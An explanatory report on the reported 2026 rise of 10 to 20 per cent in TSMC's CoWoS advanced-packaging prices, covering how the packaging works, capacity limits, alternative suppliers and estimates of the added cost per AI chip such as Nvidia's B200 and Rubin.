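# What TSMC's reported CoWoS price rise could add to the cost of AI chips, phones and laptops

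## The reported price rise and the technology it concerns

CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, is a method of joining processor dies and stacks of memory in one package. A die is the piece of silicon, cut from a round wafer, that carries a chip's circuits. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, developed the method, and Nvidia's processors for AI data centres depend on it. On 27 October 2026 the Taiwanese business newspaper Commercial Times reported that TSMC was preparing to raise the price of CoWoS by 10 to 20 per cent. TSMC has not confirmed the report.

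Commercial Times relied on unnamed people in the supply chain. Other outlets soon repeated the story, but they credited different sources. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, carried a summary by the agency InfoQuest before noon the same day that credited the newspaper by name. 东方财富网's *需求旺盛、产能吃紧！台积电据传拟上调先进封装价格 涨幅最高20%* (2026), a story from the Chinese newswire Cailianshe, credited only Taiwanese media and their industry contacts. Readers in English mostly found the story through Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which credited TrendForce, a market-research firm in Taipei. TrendForce had cited supply-chain sources and local media.

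The October figure most likely comes from one newspaper and its unnamed contacts, however many outlets carried it. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Prices May Rise 20%* (2024) opens with a notice that the firm's news desk curates the trade press and works independently of its analysts. The figure is therefore probably not a TrendForce research finding, though the firm's name may make it look like one.

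The accounts also differ on how advanced the plan was. InfoQuest reported that TSMC was preparing the rise and Cailianshe that it was planning one, while Tom's Hardware wrote that TSMC was weighing it and had yet to confirm anything. A day later, *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, still had a question mark in its headline and listed TSMC's pricing policary among the things for investors to watch. 24/7 Wall St.'s *TSMC Plans Up to 20% CoWoS Price Hike, Squeezing AI Chip Makers* (2026), an investor-feed item of 31 October, repeated a post by the analyst Beth Kindig that put the rise in "next year", meaning 2027. By then, no statement from TSMC, notice to customers or agreed 2027 price for CoWoS had come to light. However, TSMC negotiates with its customers in private, so they could have settled a price since then without it becoming public.

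### Whose prices would rise

Most English-language coverage treated the 10 to 20 per cent as TSMC's own increase. On the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 许 also wrote in *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压* that TSMC was considering a rise of that size. The article added that higher packaging costs could raise the prices of iPhones and MacBooks, a claim that depends on the kind of packaging those devices use.

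InfoQuest and Cailianshe give a different version. Both first report a rise of up to 20 per cent for TSMC, then attribute the full range of 10 to 20 per cent to a larger group of chip manufacturers and the packaging contractors that assemble and test chips for others (known as OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The two agencies wrote in different languages and for different readers, yet they agree on this point and most of the other details. Commercial Times therefore very probably reported it the same way, though the agencies' agreement is no evidence of what TSMC intends.

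If the wider reading is right, the 20 per cent ceiling applies to TSMC more certainly than the 10 per cent floor does. The report would still be accurate if TSMC raised its price by less than a contractor did, or by different amounts for different customers.

Contractors were already raising prices. DIGITIMES's *STATS ChipPAC readies broad packaging price hikes on AI-driven OSAT squeeze* (2026) reported in August that STATS ChipPAC, the Singapore-based subsidiary of the Chinese packaging group JCET, was preparing broad increases for the second half of the year and had notified some customers. TrendForce, summarising Taiwan's Economic Daily News in the summer, also said that chip designers were bearing the cost of contractors' price rises before TSMC's own 2027 increases arrived. A collective rise in October would continue that trend. All the accounts attribute the increases to a shortage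 of packaging capacity as demand spreads from graphics processors to server processors and custom AI chips.

### How a CoWoS package is built

An AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models, can work only as fast as data reaches it from memory. On an ordinary circuit board, the processor and memory sit centimetres apart, with room for a limited number of wires between them. Placing them millimetres apart and connecting them with thousands of wires gives far more bandwidth, but a circuit board cannot carry wires that fine. CoWoS runs the wires through an interposer, a thin layer under the processor and memory dies.

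TSMC makes the processor dies, tests them and saws them from their wafer. A memory maker such as SK hynix supplies finished stacks of high-bandwidth memory. For the original version of CoWoS, TSMC then builds interposers on another silicon wafer by etching narrow holes deep into the silicon, filling them with copper and laying several levels of copper wiring over the top. An interposer does no computing, but it also contains capacitors, buried in trenches, that steady the power supply to the dies above.

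The "chip on wafer" stage comes next. Machines set the processor dies and memory stacks face down on the uncut interposer wafer and solder them to it through thousands of bumps, each a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Liquid resin runs into the gap beneath the dies and hardens, so the joints survive repeated heating and cooling, and a moulding compound fills the spaces between the dies. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper-filled holes are exposed, adds a coarser set of solder bumps on that side, and saws the wafer into modules.

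In the last stage, "on substrate", each module goes onto a small, stiff board of resin and copper. This substrate spreads the connections out to a spacing that a server's circuit board can accept. A lid or stiffening ring goes on top, solder balls go underneath, and the finished package goes to testing. Contractors can do some of this work, and TrendForce reported in 2024 that ASE and Amkor were competing for the orders TSMC outsources. Mistakes cost more as assembly proceeds, because a bad joint near the end can ruin a good processor and several good memory stacks.

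TSMC has produced CoWoS in volume since 2012, according to its product page *CoWoS®*. It sells three versions, which differ mainly in the interposer. The original, CoWoS-S, uses a solid piece of silicon of up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or a square with sides of 52 millimetres. That is 3.3 times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one shot. For anything larger, TSMC recommends CoWoS-R, which replaces the silicon with layers of copper wiring in a polymer, or CoWoS-L, which sets small silicon bridges into such layers where the wiring has to be densest.

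Packages are growing quickly. According to 东方财富网, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors at the company's most recent results conference that five-reticle packages were in production with very good yields and that TSMC was developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions. By the same measure, five reticles is roughly 4,100 square millimetres and fourteen is about 11,500. A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about 70,700 square millimetres, so it could hold at most 17 five-reticle interposers or six fourteen-reticle ones, and fewer in practice because square pieces leave gaps at the round edge. Wei also mentioned CoPoS, a related method under development that uses a rectangular panel instead of a wafer, as a way to make larger packages and lower their cost.

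The CoWoS price covers the interposer and the assembly. It excludes the processor dies, which TSMC charges for separately by the wafer, and the memory, whose price the memory makers set.

### DRAM, HBM and NAND flash

This report refers to three kinds of memory. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory of phones, computers and servers, and shops usually list it as RAM. It stores each bit as an electric charge on a microscopic capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. But DRAM is fast enough that a processor can fetch data from anywhere in it in well under a millionth of a second.

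To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers thin DRAM dies, stack eight, twelve or sixteen of them, and run copper connections vertically through the stack. A stack of HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary desktop memory module. Wiring that dense needs an interposer or something similar, which is why HBM and CoWoS are nearly always used together. Phones don't use HBM, but SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make both HBM and the ordinary DRAM that phones do use, so orders for AI chips can affect the supply of phone memory even though TSMC isn't involved.

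NAND flash keeps data when the power is off because it traps charge inside an insulated layer, where the charge can stay for years. This makes it suitable for storing photographs, applications and operating systems. It is much slower than DRAM, it can erase data only in large blocks, and its cells wear out after enough rewriting. In a laptop advertised with 16 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of storage, the memory is DRAM and the storage is NAND flash. Data centres also buy NAND flash in solid-state drives, which sit elsewhere in the server, outside the CoWoS package.

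### TSMC's wafer prices for 2027

The October report followed months of stories about another TSMC price, the charge for making the chips themselves. The industry names each manufacturing process by a length in nanometres, and newer processes have smaller numbers. In June, TechNews' *台積電漲價！範圍將涵蓋所有先進製程，漲價原因則是因為這個* (2026) reported that TSMC had told customers to expect rises on the 7-nanometre process and everything newer. Earlier rumours had concerned only 3-nanometre chips. The article put the increase at 5 to 10 per cent.

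A month later Nikkei Asia, citing several people with knowledge of the matter, extended the list to older processes and gave 2027 as the starting date. 中央社's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, relayed a basic increase of 5 to 10 per cent, attributed to more expensive materials and equipment and the cost of building plants abroad. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* also gave 10 per cent as the maximum. The exact figure would vary by customer and product. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) added that TSMC had already finished negotiating with its customers.

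Buyers of chips for high-performance computing, which include AI accelerators, could pay more than the basic rise. DIGITIMES's *台積電傳2027年起漲價最高達10% HPC額外訂單加收溢價* (2026) reported a premium on their additional orders. Press accounts put it at a further 10 to 15 per cent for capacity beyond what a customer had originally booked, so it applies only to the extra wafers. The premium is unrelated to packaging, and its closeness to the October range is a coincidence.

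TSMC did respond to the July story. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, quoted a spokesperson calling the decision "not opportunistic", and according to a Central News Agency headline from the same day, the company described its pricing as strategic. In these statements, TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the percentages. It was responding to a story about wafers, not to the CoWoS report three months later.

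By September, the reported rise in wafer prices was smaller. 黃 (2026), in *台積電傳2027年再漲一波！晶圓代工最高喊漲6% 蘋果成本壓力升溫*, relayed a DIGITIMES report that prices would rise by 3 to 6 per cent from January 2027, with the 2- and 3-nanometre processes towards the top of the range and prices for older and specialised processes negotiated individually. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of a basic rise of 5 to 10 per cent. The September report is more recent, but little should have changed after July if TSMC had really concluded its negotiations by then. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so the safest estimate is a rise of 3 to 10 per cent, with the largest customers' terms unknown. TrendForce (2025), again drawing on Economic Daily News, had relayed similar forecasts for 2026, of 3 to 10 per cent for advanced processes.

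Nvidia stands to pay both increases. TrendForce (2026) cited analysts' estimates that the company would account for about 33 billion US dollars of TSMC's revenue in 2026, or 22 per cent, and named it among the customers whom the wafer price rise could affect most. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors on a 4-nanometre process and their successor, Rubin, on a 3-nanometre one, and both use CoWoS packaging. If wafer prices rose by 10 per cent and packaging prices by 20 per cent, Nvidia's combined bill from TSMC would rise by between 10 and 20 per cent, depending on packaging's share of the bill.

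### Earlier rises in the price of CoWoS

A CoWoS increase of 10 to 20 per cent has been reported before. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC N3 production and packaging prices to increase by up to 20%* cited a China Times report that TSMC wanted 10 to 20 per cent more for advanced packaging in 2025 and 5 per cent more for 3-nanometre wafers. That November, Commercial Times, which belongs to the same media group as China Times, cited a Morgan Stanley report with the same range for CoWoS. According to TrendForce's summary, Nvidia had agreed to higher prices for 2025, and the final figure would depend on how far TSMC expanded its capacity. TweakTown's *TSMC has price increases of 5-10% for 3nm, 5nm processes* put the packaging rise at 15 to 20 per cent, starting in January 2025.

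TechPowerUp reported a slower rise of 20 per cent over two years, after increases in 2022 and 2023. It linked the higher prices to a target for TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods sold, of 53 to 54 per cent by 2025. Nikkei Asia's sources instead attributed the 2026 wafer price increases to rising costs.

The precedent makes the October report more plausible, since a rise of this size would be ordinary for CoWoS. But the 2026 report relied only on unnamed people in the supply chain, while the 2024 coverage had a named bank and a named customer that had reportedly agreed to pay. None of the earlier stories includes what customers ended up paying. If the reported 2025 increase of 15 to 20 per cent took full effect, prices held steady in 2026 and a further 10 to 20 per cent followed in 2027, CoWoS would cost between 27 and 44 per cent more than in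 2024. On TechPowerUp's slower path, the same 2027 rise would leave it 32 to 44 per cent higher.

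## Why packaging capacity is short and whether customers can go elsewhere

Graphics processors for AI once accounted for most of the demand for CoWoS. Custom AI chips, designed by companies such as Amazon, now need the same packaging lines because they too sit beside stacks of HBM. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Amazon's cloud business was sending more AI chip designs to TSMC, and that its design subsidiary, Annapurna, had gained more 3-nanometre capacity. Those chips will need packaging a few months after TSMC makes them.

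Server processors are the newest source of competing demand for CoWoS. They run the ordinary software in a data centre, and AI agents add to their work by running programs and searching files during long tasks. Manufacturers also increasingly build these processors from several dies, which need dense wiring between them. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that this demand would raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share.

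Nvidia remains the largest customer. Chen and Chen reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027 (*TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*). A smaller share wouldn't necessarily mean fewer packages, since total capacity is growing. Half of 130,000 wafers a month is 65,000, while 45 per cent of 200,000 is 90,000.

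According to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), TSMC rations its packaging lines by serving AI accelerators first, and orders for server processors are moving to packaging contractors. The shortage therefore falls hardest on customers whose chips TSMC considers less urgent, whatever price they would pay.

### Why output is hard to raise

The industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers, but customers need packages, and the packages are getting bigger. If interposers were square, a 300-millimetre wafer would hold about 17 of the 3.3-reticle size, allowing for gaps at the edge, but only about 12 of the five-reticle size. If TSMC went from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 while every package grew from 3.3 reticles to five, wafer output would rise by 54 per cent but the number of packages by only 9 per cent. The effect will be smaller in practice, because some packages are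 already large and others will stay small, but growth in wafer capacity still overstates growth in the supply of packaged chips.

Testing takes up capacity too. Technicians probe the dies before assembly and test the finished package afterwards. 东方财富网 reported that AI chips need longer tests, which adds to the pressure on the contractors that do much of this work.

More lines require more machines, and equipment makers can't expand quickly either. The October coverage put delivery times at six to eight months, up from three to six. In July, Chen (2026) had already reported at least seven to nine months in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The ranges overlap and may cover different machines, so they don't show that deliveries became faster over the summer. TSMC had not yet divided its orders among its suppliers when the July report appeared. A machine ordered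 in August on those terms would ship between March and May 2027, and TSMC would then have to install it and prove that it worked before using it for customers' chips.

The suppliers feared in July that they would have to undercut one another for those orders, but by October they described the negotiations as unusually easy. TSMC normally asks for a lower price each year, or for more functions at the same price. This time, equipment makers told Commercial Times, it ordered the same machines at the existing price, which suggests it cared more about getting the machines than saving money on them.

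### How much capacity TSMC has

Most estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 lie between 125,000 and 140,000 wafers a month, and they differ partly because of timing. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), a March release from the market-research firm IDC, said that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (东方财富网, 2026), which relayed a DIGITIMES story in July, cited equipment makers who put capacity at a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. They said TSMC first planned 110,000 for the end of 2026, then passed 130,000.

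In the same month, the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 because of demand for server processors, TechNews reported. The 2026 figure rose from 120,000 to 140,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a short English digest of another TechNews story, is the weakest of these sources but gives the longest outlook.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, 2027 or later | Kind of figure |
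|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, for IDC | March | 125,000 | None | TSMC's target |
| TechNews, citing Mizuho | July | 140,000 | Forecast also raised | Bank's forecast of monthly capacity |
| 东方财富网, relaying DIGITIMES | July | Over 130,000 | About 200,000 | Year-end rate for 2026, target for 2027 |
| The same story, citing optimists in the market | July | None | 240,000 to 260,000 | Year-end rate for 2027 |
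| AsiaAI.FYI | September | 130,000 | 260,000 by 2028 | Year-end estimate for 2026, TSMC's plan for 2028 |
| 东方财富网, relaying Commercial Times | October | Over 130,000 | 200,000 | Analysts' estimates of the level reached in each year |

None of the sources presents its figure as an average for the year. If TSMC's capacity rose evenly within each year, from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 200,000 at the end of 2027, it would average 100,000 a month in 2026 and 165,000 in 2027. Multiplying the year-end rates by twelve would then overestimate output by 30 per cent in 2026 and 21 per cent in 2027.

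The figure of about 130,000 for the end of 2026 has the most support, though the July and October stories may draw on the same equipment makers. The 2027 figures are less certain. Equipment makers considered 200,000 a low estimate, but much of the machinery needed to reach it had not yet arrived.

### ASE and SPIL

Customers already have some packaging done elsewhere. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that 26 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres will ship in 2027, and that TSMC will package 85.8 per cent of them. That leaves about 3.7 million for other packaging companies.

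Taiwan's ASE is the largest packaging contractor. It and its subsidiary SPIL do part of TSMC's own CoWoS work. Zeng lists the on-substrate stage and die probing as ASE's main sources of growth, with complete packaging and final testing to follow. Only complete packaging would let a customer bypass TSMC's CoWoS lines. ASE shortens the queue when it puts modules on substrates for TSMC, but TSMC still controls the earlier and more difficult stage.

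How long a switch takes depends on how much of the work moves. TSMC can send finished modules to ASE without any change to the chip. A customer that wants ASE to do everything has to adapt the interposer to ASE's process, build samples and test them. Standard reliability tests include 1,000 hours (about six weeks) of operation at high temperature, and a failure means starting again. For a chip already in production, the full switch would probably take most of a year, so many customers would wait for their next design.

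TSMC is ASE's best-documented customer for this work. In 2024, TrendForce cited a forecast that ASE might handle 40 to 50 per cent of the on-substrate work TSMC outsourced for CoWoS-S in 2025. The server-processor orders now leaving TSMC are a more direct example of substitution. DIGITIMES expects the capacity of ASE and SPIL for such packages to pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027.

Customers who moved from TSMC to ASE would also face higher prices. In mid-2026 ASE raised its quotations for advanced packaging by up to 20 per cent or more, according to Cailianshe's *半导体涨价潮，蔓延至先进封装* (2026), which cited the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ. The increase covered both CoWoS and FoCoS, ASE's own method of joining dies closely on a substrate, and affected unnamed major American customers. It came about four months before the report of TSMC's 10 to 20 per cent rise and was at least as large.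 Neither company publishes its starting prices, so the percentages don't show which is cheaper.

ASE's chief executive, Tien Wu, gave two reasons, more expensive materials and heavier investment. ASE used to spend about US$2 billion a year on plant and equipment. It spent US$5.3 billion in 2025 and has raised its 2026 budget to US$8.5 billion, with 15 new or expanded sites under way. So customers are paying more for capacity that could later give them better alternatives.

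### Amkor

Amkor, an American contractor with most of its plants in Asia, offers a similar range of work. The DIGITIMES forecast implies that Amkor had more capacity for CoWoS-like packages than ASE and SPIL up to 2026, and the same report lists it among the contractors taking server processors from TSMC. Moving a complete package to Amkor would probably take about as long as moving it to ASE, because it would involve the same adaptation and testing.

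Amkor's planned Arizona plant would also give it a geographical advantage. In October 2024 Amkor agreed with TSMC to expand CoWoS and InFO, another TSMC packaging method, in Arizona, where TSMC makes chips. Packaging them there would avoid sending wafers to Taiwan and back. However, Amkor broke ground on the plant only in October 2025 and planned to begin production in early 2028, too late to affect a price rise in 2027.

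There is little public information about Amkor's CoWoS customers. In 2024, TrendForce cited industry sources who suggested that Apple might use Amkor's capacity in Arizona, but this was an expectation, not an order. AsiaAI.FYI's headline says Nvidia and large cloud companies are turning to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer that is also expanding in packaging. The digest attributes the shift to the shortage but names no contract.

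Amkor doesn't publish its packaging prices, but a discount seems unlikely. Cailianshe reported that other contractors were generally expected to follow ASE in raising prices, and a month later STATS ChipPAC was preparing its own increases. Wang (2026) reported in *AI fuels OSAT pricing power as chip packaging orders fill through 2027* that contractors' capacity had been tightening since late 2025, that customers had quickly filled the lines added in 2026, and that chip designers were reserving capacity beyond 2027. By October, 三立新聞網 was reporting that orders had spilled over from the leading contractors to second-tier firms.

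### Intel's EMIB

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) is the alternative that differs most from CoWoS. Instead of an interposer, it uses small silicon bridges, set into the substrate only where two dies meet, to carry the dense wiring between them. CoWoS-L also uses silicon bridges, but it holds them in an extra layer that TSMC builds on a wafer. A larger EMIB package needs a larger substrate and more bridges, but not a larger piece of a wafer, so in principle EMIB avoids the loss of output that comes with big interposers.

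EMIB can fully replace CoWoS for a chip designed to use it. Switching a chip designed for CoWoS to EMIB at short notice is hard because the processor die must be changed to have fine connections above the bridges and coarser ones elsewhere. A customer would normally choose EMIB at the design stage, a year or more before production, so an accelerator due in 2027 would already have to be designed for it.

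Intel has used EMIB in several generations of its own server processors, so the technology works in volume. In 2021, Amazon became the first outside customer Intel announced for its packaging services. Interest has grown since, but there are more reports of chip designers considering Intel than confirmed orders for large AI accelerators. Intel publishes no price for EMIB. The small bridges should save silicon, but the large substrates and any packages lost in production could offset that saving.

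Packaging losses matter a great deal because a failed package can also ruin the processor and memory inside it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported that more than 98 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packages were good. If the dies and memory in a package cost four times as much as the packaging, each extra percentage point of losses would cost about 5 per cent of the packaging price. A rival that charged 20 per cent less than TSMC but lost four more packages in every hundred would then save the customer nothing.

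Investors have pressed TSMC about EMIB. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that when Wei was asked in July about competition from Intel, he described how tight TSMC's own capacity was. In October he told investors that no other company was producing five-reticle packages in volume, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). When an analyst asked whether TSMC would take on work that a competitor failed to deliver, Wei didn't answer directly, but he said that getting customers' products to market came first. He has an obvious interest in making rivals look risky, but a customer with billions of dollars of accelerators on order would also have reason to be cautious about using one.

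### How much bargaining power TSMC has

TSMC can probably raise the price of CoWoS by 10 to 20 per cent in 2027 without losing much business that it wants to keep. The contractors are busy and have raised their own prices, and customers must choose EMIB long before production. An anonymous industry source told Commercial Times that customers no longer had time to haggle and would order if TSMC promised a delivery date. This is only one source, but the remark fits the evidence from the equipment makers and the contractors. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) also cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC had become more open about its bargaining power on its October earnings call.

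TSMC still has reasons to limit its price rises. Nvidia can bargain harder than a small customer because it buys so much that TSMC would suffer if Nvidia designed even part of its next generation for another supplier. In July TSMC said it would avoid drastic rises like memory makers' four- to fivefold increases, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026). Wei also told investors in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. A very large increase would help Intel and the contractors pay for the capacity they need to compete.

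Expansion could begin to weaken TSMC's position in late 2027. The DIGITIMES forecast implies that TSMC will package about 22.3 million accelerators that year. It would need about 155,000 wafers a month if each wafer held 12 accelerators, or about 110,000 if each held 17. Capacity would average 165,000 wafers a month if it rose evenly to 200,000, which is more than either estimate requires. Server processors, larger packages and production losses could easily use up the difference. The forecast may also be low because shortages of other parts, such as memory, limit how many accelerators companies can build. Still, on these figures, the gap could close within about a year if TSMC meets its target and demand doesn't exceed the forecast.

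TSMC has other ways to add supply. It plans 13 plants for advanced chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years. It has also placed a $2 billion order for silicon interposers with GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, according to an October headline in Wallstreetcn. CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels, should eventually help too.

A surplus would probably affect the contractors first, because TSMC would take back work it now turns away. The contractors might then cut prices to fill their new lines, giving customers a cheaper alternative to use in negotiations with TSMC. TSMC appears to settle most prices a year ahead, so capacity added in late 2027 is more likely to lower CoWoS prices in 2028 than to undo a rise in 2027.

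## What 10 to 20 per cent adds to the cost of one AI chip

The industry quotes the price of CoWoS by the wafer. The effect of a price rise on one chip therefore depends on how many working packages come from each wafer:

added cost per good package = r × P / (N × Y)

Here r is the price rise, P is the price of a CoWoS wafer, N is the number of packages that fit on it, and Y is the yield, the share of packages that work. The formula assumes that the customer pays for the whole wafer, including the packages that fail.

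Suppose CoWoS packaging costs $10,000 per wafer and every package works. With 16 packages on the wafer, packaging costs $625 per chip, and a rise of 10 to 20 per cent adds $62.50 to $125. With eight larger packages, packaging costs $1,250 per chip, and the rise adds $125 to $250.

### The price of a CoWoS wafer

The $10,000 figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026), which relayed a Commercial Times story in April. The newspaper's sources gave it as a rough average selling price and compared it with the price of a 7-nanometre wafer. Wafers made on newer processes cost more. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it estimates AI chip costs, puts a 5-nanometre wafer at about $17,500 and a 3-nanometre one at $19,000 to $20,000. CoWoS is cheaper to equip because it doesn't need the lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced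 chips, which cost more than $150 million each.

The $10,000 price per wafer excludes the dies and memory, but it is unclear whether it includes the last stage of assembly. According to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, modules go onto their substrates only after sawing, so a price per wafer might cover only the work up to that point. If TSMC charges separately for the substrate stage and raises that price too, a calculation based on $10,000 will underestimate the added cost.

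The cost of a wafer also varies widely between products. According to Epoch AI, it depends on interposer size, the number of memory stacks, wiring density and the amount of testing. Nvidia's packages are large and complicated, so they probably cost more than average. Epoch's model uses $12,000 a wafer for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, the version that Nvidia uses for Blackwell. TSMC has not published any of these prices.

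### How many packages fit on a wafer

Chip designers don't disclose the number of packages per wafer either, but the size of the interposer gives a reasonable estimate. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance* gives a maximum interposer size of 2,831 square millimetres, or 3.3 reticles, and says Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, and AMD's Instinct MI300X use interposers of this class. The B200's interposer may be slightly larger, because TSMC introduced CoWoS-L in 2024 with a 3.5-reticle version.

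If the outer 3 millimetres of a 300-millimetre wafer are unusable, as Epoch assumes, a regular grid holds 16 square interposers at either size. A seventeenth would fit only if one row were out of line with the others, which would make the wafer harder to saw. AMD's newer Instinct MI350 also uses CoWoS-S, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Since CoWoS-S interposers can be no larger than 3.3 reticles, at least 16 should fit on a wafer for that chip too.

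Rubin needs a larger package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* and TVBS both put it at four reticles, or about 3,300 square millimetres. A wafer holds 12 squares of that size in a regular grid, allowing for saw cuts.

The number of packages per wafer falls in steps as the packages get larger. A wafer holds 12 at five reticles, the same as at four, because the larger squares use space at the edge that the smaller ones would leave empty. At 5.5 reticles, the grid holds only nine. Li (2026) reported in *Chips* in August that TSMC was already mass-producing packages of that size. Real interposers may be rectangular, which would change the counts by a few in either direction.

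A forecast by the Swiss bank UBS suggests that these counts may be slightly too high for Nvidia. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* that UBS expected the company to need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and to produce 7.4 million graphics processors. That is 10.9 processors per wafer, although a mixture of Blackwell and Rubin should give between 12 and 16. Failed packages could explain part of the gap, as could wafers for other Nvidia products or for processors to be finished in 2027. At 10.9 processors per wafer and $10,000 a wafer, packaging costs about $920 per processor and the rise adds $92 to $183.

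### Adding yield

Epoch models the yield of CoWoS-S at 95 to 99 per cent. For the B200, which uses CoWoS-L, it models a wider range of 65 to 95 per cent because many Blackwell packages were defective early in production. Yields have improved since then.

The table assumes a 98 per cent yield, in line with the figure Chen reported. It gives each result at both the reported average price of $10,000 and Epoch's price for the relevant version of CoWoS.

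| Package | Packages per wafer | Packaging cost at $10,000 a wafer | Added by a 10 to 20 per cent rise | Packaging cost at Epoch's price | Added by a 10 to 20 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI300X | 16 | $638 | $64 to $128 | $765 | $77 to $153 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | $638 | $64 to $128 | $1,084 | $108 to $217 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 12 | $850 | $85 to $170 | $1,446 | $145 to $289 |
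| A 5.5-reticle CoWoS-L package | 9 | $1,134 | $113 to $227 | $1,927 | $193 to $385 |

A lower yield would increase every figure. With an 80 per cent yield, the B200's packaging would cost $781 at the reported price, and the rise would add $78 to $156. The wafer price matters more, since using $17,000 instead of $10,000 raises both the packaging cost and the increase in dollars by 70 per cent.

### Why package size can matter more than the price rise

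Rubin's larger package would cost Nvidia $213 more per chip than the B200's, even if TSMC kept its price at $10,000 a wafer. A 20 per cent price rise would add only $128 to the cost of packaging a B200. With both changes, Nvidia would pay about $1,020 to package a Rubin processor, 60 per cent more than it pays for a B200 now. The larger package would account for more of that increase than the higher price.

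The price rise would add more to the cost of larger packages, because fewer fit on a wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (2026) relayed a Commercial Times report on CoPoS, TSMC's planned panel-based method. Sources expected a panel 310 millimetres square to hold nine to twelve chips where a wafer holds four. At four to a $10,000 wafer, each package would cost at least $2,500, and a 10 to 20 per cent rise would add $250 to $500. CoPoS could therefore save customers more than the reported rise would cost them, if a panel isn't much more expensive than a wafer. Commercial Times reported a target of the end of 2028 for large-scale production.

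Nvidia seems to have changed at least one design partly for this reason. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report April 2026* (2026) reported that Nvidia had switched Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, from four processor dies on one interposer to two dies on each of two interposers. The market-research firm attributed the change to the cost of CoWoS, limited capacity, the reticle limit and the risk that a very large package would warp.

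A customer who pays more for a bigger package normally gets more processing power or memory, and the cost of each calculation may even fall. A price rise on an unchanged package has no such benefit.

### Packaging as a share of the B200's cost

The most detailed published breakdown covers the B200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* lists HBM as the largest item, at $2,900. Packaging costs $1,100, and the two processor dies together cost $900. Dies and memory lost in failed packages add about $1,000, with a range of $420 to $1,700. The remaining $500 or so covers power components, the circuit board, and final assembly and testing.

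Epoch based its packaging figure on TSMC's revenue rather than on a wafer price. It took the share of revenue that comes from advanced packaging, estimated how much of that was CoWoS and how much of the CoWoS revenue came from Nvidia, and divided the result by the expected number of Blackwell chips. The figure is very close to the $1,084 in the table, which comes from Epoch's wafer price and a count of 16 packages. This makes $17,000 a more believable price for CoWoS-L, although both estimates come from Epoch and may share some data.

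On Epoch's figures, a 10 to 20 per cent rise in packaging prices adds $110 to $220 to the production cost of a B200, or 1.7 to 3.4 per cent. At $10,000 a wafer, the rise adds 1 to 2 per cent. Epoch cites selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, so an extra $110 to $220 is 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of what a buyer pays.

Epoch priced the B200's 192 gigabytes of HBM at about $15 a gigabyte. An increase of $1.15 a gigabyte, or just under 8 per cent, would add as much to the chip's cost as the full 20 per cent rise in packaging prices. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes, so the same increase per gigabyte would add 1.5 times as much to its cost.

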